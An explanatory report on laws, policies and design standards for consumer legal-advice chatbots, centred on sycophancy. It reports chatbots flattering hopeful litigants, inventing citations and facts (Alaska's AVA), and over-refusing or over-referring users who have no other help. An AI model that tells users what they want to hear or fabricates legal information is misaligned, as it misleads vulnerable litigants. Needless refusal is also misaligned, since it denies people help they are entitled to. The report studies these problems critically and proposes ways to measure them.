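A committee of the state's lawyers supported the bill but thought it too broad. The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026) points out that the bill treated law the same way as land surveying and interior design, and warns that it could discourage legitimate uses of AI. The committee wanted legislators to address one profession at a time, as Nevada, Utah and Illinois had done by starting with mental health.

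New York senators amended *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025) on May 26, 2026. The amended bill would bar operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. Individuals could no longer sue, but the attorney general could sue for up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a violation that lasted a year. An operator could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine.

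All three answers about the settlement would probably be lawful under this version, as long as the chatbot did not pose as a lawyer. Some users ask it to do that, like the British user who opened with "Act as a senior UK family law solicitor". The bill excuses an operator if the user intentionally got around its safeguards or terms of service. If the terms forbid using the chatbot for personal legal advice, the operator could argue that anyone who asked for a solicitor had broken them. Most people who write such prompts, however, are only trying to get a better answer.

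The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5, four days after the Assembly's version became ready for a vote. The two-year session runs through the end of 2026, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

### The CHATBOT Act

A bill in Congress would apply a similar idea nationally. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, and six colleagues introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Curbing Harmful AI Tools By Offering Transparency Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, on March 18. It covers legal services, health care, finance and accounting. A company that deploys a chatbot could not provide output that a reasonable user would take to:

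- indicate or imply that it has a license it does not have; *and*
- falsely indicate or imply that a licensed human provided or checked the output.

The bill defines "imply" broadly. A chatbot could imply that it has a license by claiming credentials or made-up experience, or by giving the kind of "authoritative and conclusive" advice that usually comes only from a professional. The bill exempts general information and guidance on procedure that is not specific to the user.

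The general answer about reopening a settlement would therefore be allowed. Whether the other two are allowed depends on how the word "and" is read. If a company breaks the law only by doing both things on the list, ChatGPT could give confident legal advice under its own name, because nobody would think a human lawyer had checked it. If each item is a separate offense, the first comes close to banning confident legal advice. A statement by Doris Matsui, one of the sponsors, on Rep. Kevin Mullin's website supports the second reading. She describes pretending to be a professional and falsely claiming an expert's approval as two things a chatbot "cannot" do.

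Either way, a company could reduce its risk by making the chatbot sound less certain. Users might then trust it less, which would help when it is wrong. But a cautious answer can also be sycophantic. "You may well have strong grounds to reopen this" is not conclusive, but it would still encourage the woman to file.

The bill would let more parties sue than New York's. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states could enforce it, and an injured person could claim their actual loss or up to $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The $5,000 option would help users of free chatbots, who may find their loss hard to prove. A court could triple the award for a deliberate violation, and a winning plaintiff would also recover lawyers' fees. The wording might even let a user's opponent in court sue, if an opponent like Nippon could show that an illegal answer had injured it.

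The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the day Mullin introduced it and does not appear to have advanced since. It will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The bill tracker wtfvote.us (2026) lists a separate Senate bill with the same short name, which Ted Cruz introduced in April and which also went to a committee.

Another federal proposal is a draft House bill from July, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026). It would forbid chatbot companies to imply that their output is equivalent to a licensed lawyer's or to describe a user's chats as confidential. The confidentiality rule might stop people from typing in things that an opponent could later obtain.

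### DoNotPay and the FTC's proposed policy

American consumer law already forbids companies to deceive their customers, whether or not the companies practice law. The FTC used it against DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC (2025), the company never tested whether its documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and had no lawyers check them. The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the claims.

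The commissioners approved the final order 5 to 0 in January 2025. It required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence to support the claim.

The order restricts what DoNotPay promises but not what it tells customers about their disputes. A company that never compares its chatbot to a lawyer could give the same advice without breaking such an order. If a company does make the comparison, requiring evidence for it could still be useful. A test like DLawBench, in which the client is partly wrong, would be stronger evidence than a bar exam score.

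The AI accuracy policy that the FTC proposed in July 2026 goes further. It would treat companies as likely to deceive consumers if they "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The concern is mainly political. President Trump had ordered the FTC to address state laws that require changes to truthful AI output, and the FTC (2026) gives Colorado's AI law as an example. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) quotes another example, in which a developer secretly trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

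Kahana acknowledges that the proposal does not mention sycophancy, but he reasonably infers that it could still apply. A company would have a good argument that sycophancy usually gives users what they seem to want, and so does not steer the output away from their objectives. The FTC would have to argue that someone who asks about a lawyer's letter wants the truth about it, even if she hopes for a particular answer. A company could also avoid liability by disclosing what its model is designed to do, though Arnold & Porter reads the proposal as requiring a notice prominent enough to change what people expect.

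The EFF, a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal (EFF, 2026). It argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by having the agency judge which AI answers are accurate enough, and that it exceeds the agency's powers. The First Amendment argument has some force for legal questions, because competent lawyers often disagree about whether a court would undo a settlement. Public comments closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

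### Upsolve v. James

Restrictions on legal advice also raise free-speech problems when the adviser is human. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train nonlawyers to give New Yorkers free advice on answering debt-collection lawsuits using the state courts' simple check-box form. The volunteers, who included John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, risked prosecution for unauthorized practice of law because they would have told people how to respond in their own cases.

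Upsolve and Udo-Okon sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, in January 2022. That May, a federal district judge blocked the state from enforcing the law against their program. He held that the law restricted speech because of its content, a kind of restriction the government can seldom justify.

In September 2025, a federal appeals court canceled that order. The court agreed that the law restricted the volunteers' speech but considered the law content-neutral, because it limits who may advise people about their own cases regardless of the adviser's views. New York therefore faces an easier test, under which it must show that the law serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The appeals court sent the case back to the district court to apply that test.

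A chatbot company would have a harder case than Upsolve. Upsolve's volunteers would have had training, a script and one form to explain, while a chatbot will discuss almost anything. Courts also have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, though users have their own interest in receiving information. Still, the Upsolve case shows how much harm a strict rule can do, since even basic help with the form could save someone from a default judgment.

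### What OpenAI's usage policy changed

OpenAI's usage policies of October 29, 2025, forbid using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Social media posts soon claimed that ChatGPT would no longer discuss law or medicine. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that this was untrue and that the model's behavior had not changed. An earlier policy had placed a similar restriction on developers who built products on OpenAI's models.

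Later tests support Singhal's account. GPT-5.1, released a couple of weeks after the new policy, drafted legal documents with invented citations for Liu and colleagues. When John and colleagues told ChatGPT in early 2026 to act as a senior jurist, it gave verdicts on 60 disputes. O'Neal also notes in *Pro Se Filings On the Rise with AI, LLM Support* that users can still get the chatbot to do legal work.

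The policy binds users but doesn't stop the software from answering them. The woman with the settlement could still get all three answers, but asking for the second or third might break rules she has probably never read. OpenAI can then cite the policy if she or her former insurer blames the company.

OpenAI's policy forbids people to use ChatGPT for personal legal advice, but the company still lets ChatGPT give it, which protects OpenAI better than it protects users. OpenAI could have enforced the policy by making ChatGPT refuse such requests, but users would have lost useful help along with the bad advice.

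### Bans, disclaimers and people with no other help

The argument for a ban is that laypeople struggle to recognize bad legal advice, especially from a chatbot that agrees with them. A ban would also protect opposing parties. Kristin White, a lawyer who defends employers, told Bloomberg Law that cases against self-represented people can cost 10% to 15% more than usual. She suspects that most of these people use AI, and she attributes the extra cost to larger settlement demands, more motions and more disputes over evidence.

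O'Neal adds that even good software cannot replace a person who knows the judges and can "firmly and kindly tell a litigant no". This is a fair criticism of chatbots that flatter, but a ban on personal advice would also stop an honest chatbot from saying no. Users would get only the general rules and have to apply them to their own cases, where laypeople tend to make mistakes.

The effect of a ban also depends on what people would do without the chatbot. Some would pay a lawyer or visit a free clinic, and most of the chatbot users in the British survey had other sources of help. But a defendant in a debt case might never respond without the chatbot's imperfect advice, and the court may then enter a default judgment.

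Disclaimers avoid this drawback because they don't change the advice, but that also means they don't prevent the harm it causes. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken the effect of sycophancy. New York's bill would require that kind of notice, in type at least as large as the largest on the website. A warning that the chatbot is not a lawyer might work better, but the experiments did not test one. Legislators keep proposing warnings, and Gluck and Fryc, who track chatbot bills, have a separate category for mandatory disclaimers on legal, financial and medical advice.

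Utah's sandbox and the authorization of Garfield offer more than either approach, because they let software give personal help and make someone answerable for the results. But a company has to apply, and the companies behind the free chatbots that most people use have little reason to, since their chatbots already give the same help without permission.

### The law that names sycophancy

None of the rules on legal practice depends on whether a chatbot has shaped its answer to please the user. A New York statute does mention this problem, but legislators wrote it with children in mind. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, according to an Associated Press report by Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

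The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" features of AI companions, including output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy with the user" and output implying that the chatbot has a professional relationship with the user. Its definition of a companion is broad enough to cover ChatGPT, since it includes any generative AI that people talk to in ordinary language and that adapts its responses as the conversation goes on.

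The law also protects adults whose age has not been checked, because a company may provide these features only to someone it has verified is not a minor. For now, it cannot rely on a user's word alone. A 45-year-old New Yorker who asks about an eviction without going through an age check should therefore get a chatbot that does not flatter her. That protection ends once the company confirms her age. The law does not require companies to make the chatbot less sycophantic for everyone, though that might be simpler.

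The law exempts systems that only provide research or technical assistance and cannot respond on other topics, so a chatbot that discusses only law could perhaps flatter anyone without violating the ban. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

The statute does not define sycophancy. If a chatbot agrees that a tenant has a good defense, the attorney general would have to show that it agreed because the tenant wanted it to, not because the defense was good. Kahana's comparison, in which only the user's hopes change, would be one way to show this.

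Older laws may reach adults sooner. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The main allegations concern delusions, dangerous medical advice and help planning violence. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for young users and will keep adding safeguards. If a court accepts that designing a chatbot to be agreeable can deceive its users, a state could make the same argument on behalf of a litigant whose chatbot told her what she wanted to hear about her case.

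## Design standards for consumer legal assistants

New York's law bans flattery but does not specify how a chatbot should answer someone who hopes to hear that their case is strong. Lawyers, researchers and courts have proposed standards for what a legal assistant should do and how its developer should test it, but few are binding. Eran Kahana's proposal deals with sycophancy most directly.

### Kahana's two triggers

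Kahana first called for hard-coded refusals that no user could override. In *Designed to Agree*, a later essay for Stanford Law School, he still wants refusals, but only after the first personal answer. He argues that refusing at that first answer would be too early, because sycophancy builds up over many agreeable answers as the conversation moves through four stages, from a tailored explanation to a recommendation or a drafted document.

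He proposes two triggers instead:

- **The boundary trigger** fires when the chatbot is about to recommend an action to a particular person or write a document to sign or file. The chatbot then asks for missing facts about jurisdiction, separates what the user claims from what the record shows, presents the counterarguments and adjusts its confidence to the evidence.
- **The heightened-risk trigger** fires when the user mentions a deadline, possible criminal charges, a final judgment against them or a lawyer who already represents them. The chatbot stops working on the task and directs the user to a licensed lawyer.

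Graciela Dela Torre's conversation would have set off both. Kahana thinks ChatGPT could have explained the rule on reopening cases and how courts treat signed releases, then referred her to a lawyer. It should not have judged her lawyer's letter based on her preferred version of events or written the motions.

The boundary trigger is the better of the two ideas because it makes the chatbot look for the facts and defenses that a one-sided account leaves out. But it depends on good questions. In the LexPilot experiments, questions that missed the important facts made predictions worse than asking no questions at all. *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) evaluated a system that asks follow-up questions to match people with the right legal category. Cheap models were good at the sorting, but writing good questions in plain language seemed to need a more expensive one.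 A company that runs its free chatbot on a cheap model may therefore gain little from adding the trigger.

Kahana also argues that none of the boundary steps counts as legal advice in Illinois, because questions, sorting and caution are not conclusions about a case. This is convincing for a question about where the user lives, but less convincing for the counterarguments, because a statement like "The insurer will argue that your release covers this claim" comes close to an opinion on the user's case.

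The heightened-risk trigger is too broad, because almost everyone who has just been sued has a deadline. A defendant who types "I have 14 days to answer this debt claim" would get a referral to a lawyer she probably cannot afford, though she might get more help by leaving out the date. A safer response would tell her how to confirm the deadline, link to the court's answer form and then suggest where to get help. The trigger would also stop people from asking a chatbot to explain an email from their own lawyer, as some of the British users did.

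### The preference-sensitivity test

Kahana's preference-sensitivity test is the comparison already described for Dela Torre's letter, in which a chatbot assesses the same text for a neutral user and for one who lets slip the answer she wants. The developer compares the conclusions, the stated confidence, the authorities cited, the treatment of unfavorable law and the recommended action. The developer then changes a fact that should matter and checks that the answer changes too.

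Kahana gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the letter explains that a signed release makes a settlement binding, and the chatbot assesses the release 20 times in each version. It calls the release invalid in 2 of 20 runs (10%) when the user is neutral and in 9 of 20 (45%) when the user is hopeful. This 35-point shift should be zero, because hoping that a release is invalid is not evidence that it is. In another version, the user is neutral but never signed the release, and the chatbot calls it invalid in 18 of 20 runs (90%). This 80-point shift from the neutral user who signed should occur, because a missing signature is a good reason to change the answer.

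| Invented chatbot | Neutral user | Hopeful user | Neutral user, release never signed | Shift from hope | Shift from the missing signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 35 points | 80 points |
| Independent and responsive | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 | 80 points |
| Always calls the release valid | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Always refuses to answer | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

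The last two rows show why chatbots that always disagree or always refuse also fail. Both avoid flattering the hopeful user but are useless to someone who never signed anything. Kahana counts a refusal as an answer, so a developer cannot get a good result by making the chatbot decline hard questions. A chatbot that always contradicts the user's hopes would talk people out of good claims.

Developers need enough runs to distinguish a real effect from chance. If hope had no effect, a gap as large as 2 against 9 would still appear about 3 times in 100. A gap of 2 against 4 would be almost no evidence of an effect. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% reliably, a developer would need about 700 runs of each version. Kahana also recommends testing whole conversations, because a chatbot can pass a single-question test and still drift as the exchange gets longer.

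The hint must not add facts that could affect the legal answer, which can be difficult to ensure. "I hope he's wrong" adds no relevant facts, but "he rushed me into signing" might. The test also measures only whether a chatbot's answers are independent of the user's feelings, not whether they are legally correct. A chatbot that consistently overlooks an exception for fraud would do so however the user felt about the letter, so developers would still need a test of legal accuracy such as DLawBench.

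### Measuring and reducing the effect of framing

SWAY, which Bhalla and Gligorić published in April 2026, applies a similar comparison to many prompts. They took 500 prompts from each of three datasets and added a sentence to each that pushed toward or away from one answer, such as "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case". The sentences varied in grammar and certainty but added no facts. Each model had to reply with a single word or letter, so the researchers did not need another model to interpret the answers.

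Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is:

S = log₁₀ (share choosing an answer when pushed toward it ÷ share choosing it when pushed away)

A score of 0 means the user's push made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model was ten times as likely to choose an answer when the user pushed for it as when the user pushed against it. A negative score means the model tended to go against the user. If a chatbot called a release invalid in 45% of runs when the user pushed for that answer and in 5% when the user pushed against it, the score would be log₁₀ 9, or about 0.95.

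The score can exaggerate differences because it is a ratio. Mistral's highest score, 5.97, would mean it was almost a million times as likely to pick an answer when pushed toward it. But a model gets that score if it picks the answer 93% of the time when pushed in one direction and never when pushed in the other, because the tiny constant then replaces the zero. A difference in percentage points, like the 35 points in the release example, is easier to interpret.

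The researchers then tried to reduce the effect on debate questions. They first told the models, "Do not be sycophantic," and instructed them not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This helped some models a little but made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. It helped least when the user sounded certain, which is when it was most needed. Litigants should not rely on adding such a line to a prompt.

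A longer method worked better. The researchers showed each model ten worked examples of the following steps, then asked it to do the same:

1. Identify what the user's wording suggests.
2. Consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. State the answer it would give if it ignored the user's assumption.
5. Weigh both possibilities and give a final answer.

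The table shows this method's scores when users sounded most certain. In the last column, a value of 1 would mean the user's pressure had no effect.

| Model | Score | Likelihood of an answer when pushed toward it, relative to when pushed away |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.01 | 1.0 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 1.0 times |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.06 | 1.1 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.09 | 0.8 times |
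| Gemma 3 4B | 0.37 | 2.3 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.37 | 0.4 times |

Claude Opus improved most, from 1.40. Gemma still followed the user to some extent. Claude Haiku, which already resisted users on these questions, went further against them, a mild version of the constant disagreement that Kahana warns about. The models' replies remained fairly evenly split between yes and no, so they had not simply started giving everyone the same answer. Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence for or against a claim.

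The results are encouraging for legal assistants, but Bhalla and Gligorić tested no legal questions and no real users. Yes-or-no answers also don't capture many of the errors possible in a legal memo, such as an omitted defense. Still, a developer could build the steps into a chatbot, although processing would take longer. A litigant can roughly replicate them by asking about the dispute in two separate conversations, once as themselves and once as the other side.

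### What lay users and legal aid workers want

Margaret Hagan, who runs Stanford's Legal Design Lab, started from what people with legal problems need. In *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI* (2024), community members discussed how they would use AI to deal with problems such as an eviction notice, and compared simple and complex interfaces. In a later study, *Measuring What Matters*, 46 community members tried AI legal tools and 21 legal professionals ranked the criteria for a good answer. Legal experts also rated real AI answers.

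They considered mistakes about procedure, such as a wrong deadline or court name, the most harmful. An accurate answer also had to tell people what to do next, which a statement like "Your landlord is violating tenant laws" does not. Some accurate advice is also dangerous. Many states let tenants withhold rent when a landlord refuses to make repairs, but a tenant who gets the procedure wrong can face eviction, so Hagan wants this advice to come with a clear warning. She also found that too many warnings to consult a lawyer can discourage people from acting at all.

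Users and experts both gave legal citations a low priority. That makes sense for someone who has just received an eviction notice, the stage Hagan studied, but it would be poor guidance for a chatbot that drafts court filings, because the judge will look up the cases cited.

One of her examples shows how hard it is to be both helpful and accurate. She recommends telling a tenant to respond within a short time, "often 7 days", while noting that the period may differ. A tenant who has only five days could lose the case by relying on that answer. The chatbot could instead tell the tenant where to find the date on the notice and how to confirm it with the court.

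The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* turns this research into criteria for rating answers. A good answer is specific to the user's location, includes questions about key missing information and gives contact details for organizations that can help. The criteria also reward empathy and encouragement to act. A sycophantic reply to Dela Torre could have scored well on both. None of the criteria measures whether the answer would change if the user hoped for something else, and a rater who reads one answer at a time could not tell. Adding Kahana's comparison to Hagan's criteria would fix this.

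### What published standards require

The Legal Services Board's *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026) reviews 234 documents from 70 organizations. Most were guidance, only 8% were binding regulation, and four came from consumer and advice organizations. The documents covered data protection and transparency best and the identification of vulnerable users worst. Many were written on the assumption that the software would reach the public through a lawyer. People who use AI directly therefore lack some of the protections they would have if a lawyer used it for them.

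The Legal Services Board also surveyed 1,000 adults in England and Wales, and 57% favored mandatory regulation over voluntary standards alone. Respondents considered five protections essential: a minimum guarantee of accuracy, informed consent before any consequential action, some human oversight, a remedy when things go wrong and protection of personal data. They came from a panel that the Legal Services Board (2026) describes as drawn from users of legal services, so people who have never been able to get legal help may be underrepresented.

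American organizations have proposed attaching similar conditions to permission to operate. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing unauthorized practice of law regulations to embrace technology* suggests allowing vetted AI tools that meet requirements on disclosure, data security and transparency. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026) proposes that regulators publicly promise not to prioritize action against tools that meet stated conditions. Colorado adopted the first general policy of this kind in September 2025. A regulator can introduce such a policy quickly but can also withdraw it, and the policy gives a company no defense if a user sues.

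The table compares Kahana's essay, the Stanford criteria, and the protections listed by IAALS, the University of Denver institute that helped write the proposal to regulators. It also includes the Alaska Court System's rules for its own chatbot, from *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*. A dash means there is no specific requirement.

| | Kahana | Stanford Legal Design Lab | IAALS | Alaska's AVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
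| Sources | Cited authorities should not change with the user's hopes | Cite primary law; prefer local, expert and public-interest sources | General accuracy and reliability | Only the court's own web pages, with links in every answer |
| Jurisdiction | Ask for missing facts | Match the user's state, county or city | – | Alaska only |
| Deadlines | Stop and refer the user | Do not misstate them | – | General procedure only |
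| Uncertainty | Match confidence to the evidence; show counterarguments | Warn of possible mistakes | Transparency; no misleading claims | Warn of mistakes; tell users to check the linked pages |
| Referral | A licensed lawyer | Specific local services, forms and tools | Qualified human help when needed | The court's self-help pages |
| Privacy | – | – | Privacy and informed consent | Users should give no personal information; the court keeps transcripts |
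| Testing with lay users | Repeated test runs, with no lay users required | Lay users helped develop the criteria | – | User testing before launch |

Some of these requirements conflict. A chatbot needs details to give a useful answer, but AVA asks users not to provide personal information. Users may provide it anyway. Kuk and Harasta report that the amount of detail was "staggering" when Frank Bold's staff removed personal information from their Czech users' questions. A chatbot could reduce the conflict by asking only for the facts it needs, such as the county and the date on the notice, and by deleting names automatically.

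Courts also have to decide which principle takes priority when principles conflict. The Legal Technology Advisory Committee's *Outline of Issues* (2026), from Colorado's courts, proposes explicitly ranking principles such as justice, transparency and privacy when giving guidance to self-represented people. A ranking would at least make the choice between privacy and a more complete answer visible.

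### Alaska's probate chatbot

AVA helps people with probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. Alaska's court system worked on it with LawDroid, a legal technology company, using a grant from the National Center for State Courts. The work took more than fifteen months, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) reports that the court system released AVA in January 2026.

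The developers had told AVA to use only the court's material, but it still invented information. When the team asked where to find legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, a state with no law school. Early versions also offered too much sympathy. Hagan's criteria reward empathy, but test users were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss and wanted to know which form to file, so the team removed the condolences.

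The team testing AVA wrote 91 questions but found that checking the answers took people too long. They cut the list to 16, including complicated questions, common ones and some that AVA had previously got wrong. The shorter list was sensible for repeated checks, but 16 questions are too few to measure the overall error rate well. If a chatbot answered 16 randomly chosen questions perfectly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 17%, compared with about 3% for a perfect score on 91. AVA's 16 questions were not chosen at random, so no precise limit applies to it.

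The team also narrowed the goal. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, had wanted AVA to listen to people's situations and guide them, as staff at the self-help center do, but she concluded that chatbots were not yet accurate and complete enough for that. AVA does not tell people what to do, predict results, review documents or answer questions about other kinds of cases. These limits remove most opportunities for sycophancy, because AVA never has to judge whether the user is right, but they also remove much of the help that people want from a chatbot.

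AVA is cheap to run, at about 11 cents for 20 questions in one setup. Testing and correcting it was the expensive part, and that work will continue because the team expects to check AVA again whenever the underlying model changes. Other builders have had similar trouble. Students at the Stanford Legal Design Lab spent six months of 2026 designing and testing legal aid tools, which still needed much more work before a pilot.

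A chatbot run by Nevada's courts provides better evidence of how these tools perform with the public. It directs self-represented people to reliable information on family law. Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) reports that law professor Keith Porcaro and his students rated the chatbot's answers in 1,462 user sessions. They judged the answers helpful and actionable in about 46% of the sessions and harmful in 1%, meaning wrong or misleading in a way that could hurt someone who followed them. The students recommended better detection of emergencies and more specific referrals, for example to child protective services.

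A 1% rate of harmful answers may be acceptable if the alternative is a general chatbot that does worse, but not if the court's ordinary web page does better. Porcaro likewise argues that courts should compare a chatbot with every other form of help they could offer. The ratings cover only the answers, so nobody knows how many of the 15 people acted on bad information or how many of the 670 solved their problem.

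### When no lawyer is available

Three of the standards in the table call for referring users to human help, but many users turned to a chatbot because they could not get it. *Justice Gap*, a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds American legal aid, found that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their civil legal problems. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) cites this figure and argues that tools for the public need different tests from tools for lawyers, partly because self-represented people may treat an answer as the best guidance they can get.

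Bednarz and colleagues estimate that more than 100 million Americans earn too much for legal aid but cannot afford a lawyer. "Consult a licensed attorney" would have been useless advice for Nan Zhong, who had already tried about 80 lawyers and organizations.

A referral standard should require chatbots to give users information they can act on. For a debt defendant, that could be the court's answer form, the opening hours of its self-help center and the phone number of a legal aid office that takes debt cases in her county. If nobody can take the case, the chatbot should continue with the safest part of the task, such as explaining the form, and keep pointing out the weaknesses in her position. Refusing to help further is easier to justify when a mistake could be very serious and free help exists, as it does for many people facing criminal charges.

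### Friction and less careful chatbots

Questions, counterarguments and pauses make a chatbot slower and less pleasant to use. Someone who wants a motion tonight can switch to another chatbot that will write it immediately. No study of legal users appears to have measured how often people switch, but experiments on sycophancy make such switching plausible. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated sycophantic replies as better, and participants in Rathje and colleagues' study considered the challenging chatbots biased.

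Rules that apply only to specialized legal tools could make this worse. Jeff Ward of Duke Law, quoted by IAALS, complains that current rules make it hardest for people with professional obligations to build legal technology and "easiest for those carrying none". A legal aid office's tool might ask ten questions before drafting a letter that a general chatbot would draft without asking any. The Legal Services Board's review notes that the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google already serve as unofficial standards, which the companies can change at any time. English legal regulators have no power over unregulated companies that offer AI products to the public.

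Preference-sensitivity testing avoids much of this problem because developers do it before release, where users never see it. The hidden reasoning steps in SWAY would add some delay but no extra questions. A standard for general chatbots could begin with these two methods and reserve visible interruptions for just before the chatbot writes a document for the user to sign or file. Even then, one well-chosen question, such as "Did you sign a release?", would probably drive away fewer users than a long checklist.

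### Why the standards need trials

Most of the proposals rest on expert judgment or on what people said they wanted. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) examined all of the New York courts' rules and guidelines on AI and found that these relied on training, checklists and human review instead of evidence about how often the tools fail. *There is no free benchmark* found little public information on how often even products sold to lawyers invent law or reaffirm a user's incorrect assumptions.

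Simulated users can find some problems cheaply. The British Ministry of Justice is developing a chatbot for parents in disputes over child arrangements and can test it at scale with AI personas. But a persona follows its instructions, and may not give up halfway through or hide an embarrassing fact as a real parent might. Tests with real people also have to measure more than satisfaction, since users tend to like sycophantic answers.

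A legal aid organization could test whether its chatbot should ask for missing facts and show the other side's arguments before drafting. It would randomly assign users to a version that does this or one that drafts straight away. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group finished the conversation, switched to another chatbot, filed on time and got a better result. If the questions improved the drafts but drove away half the users, the organization would need to ask fewer questions.
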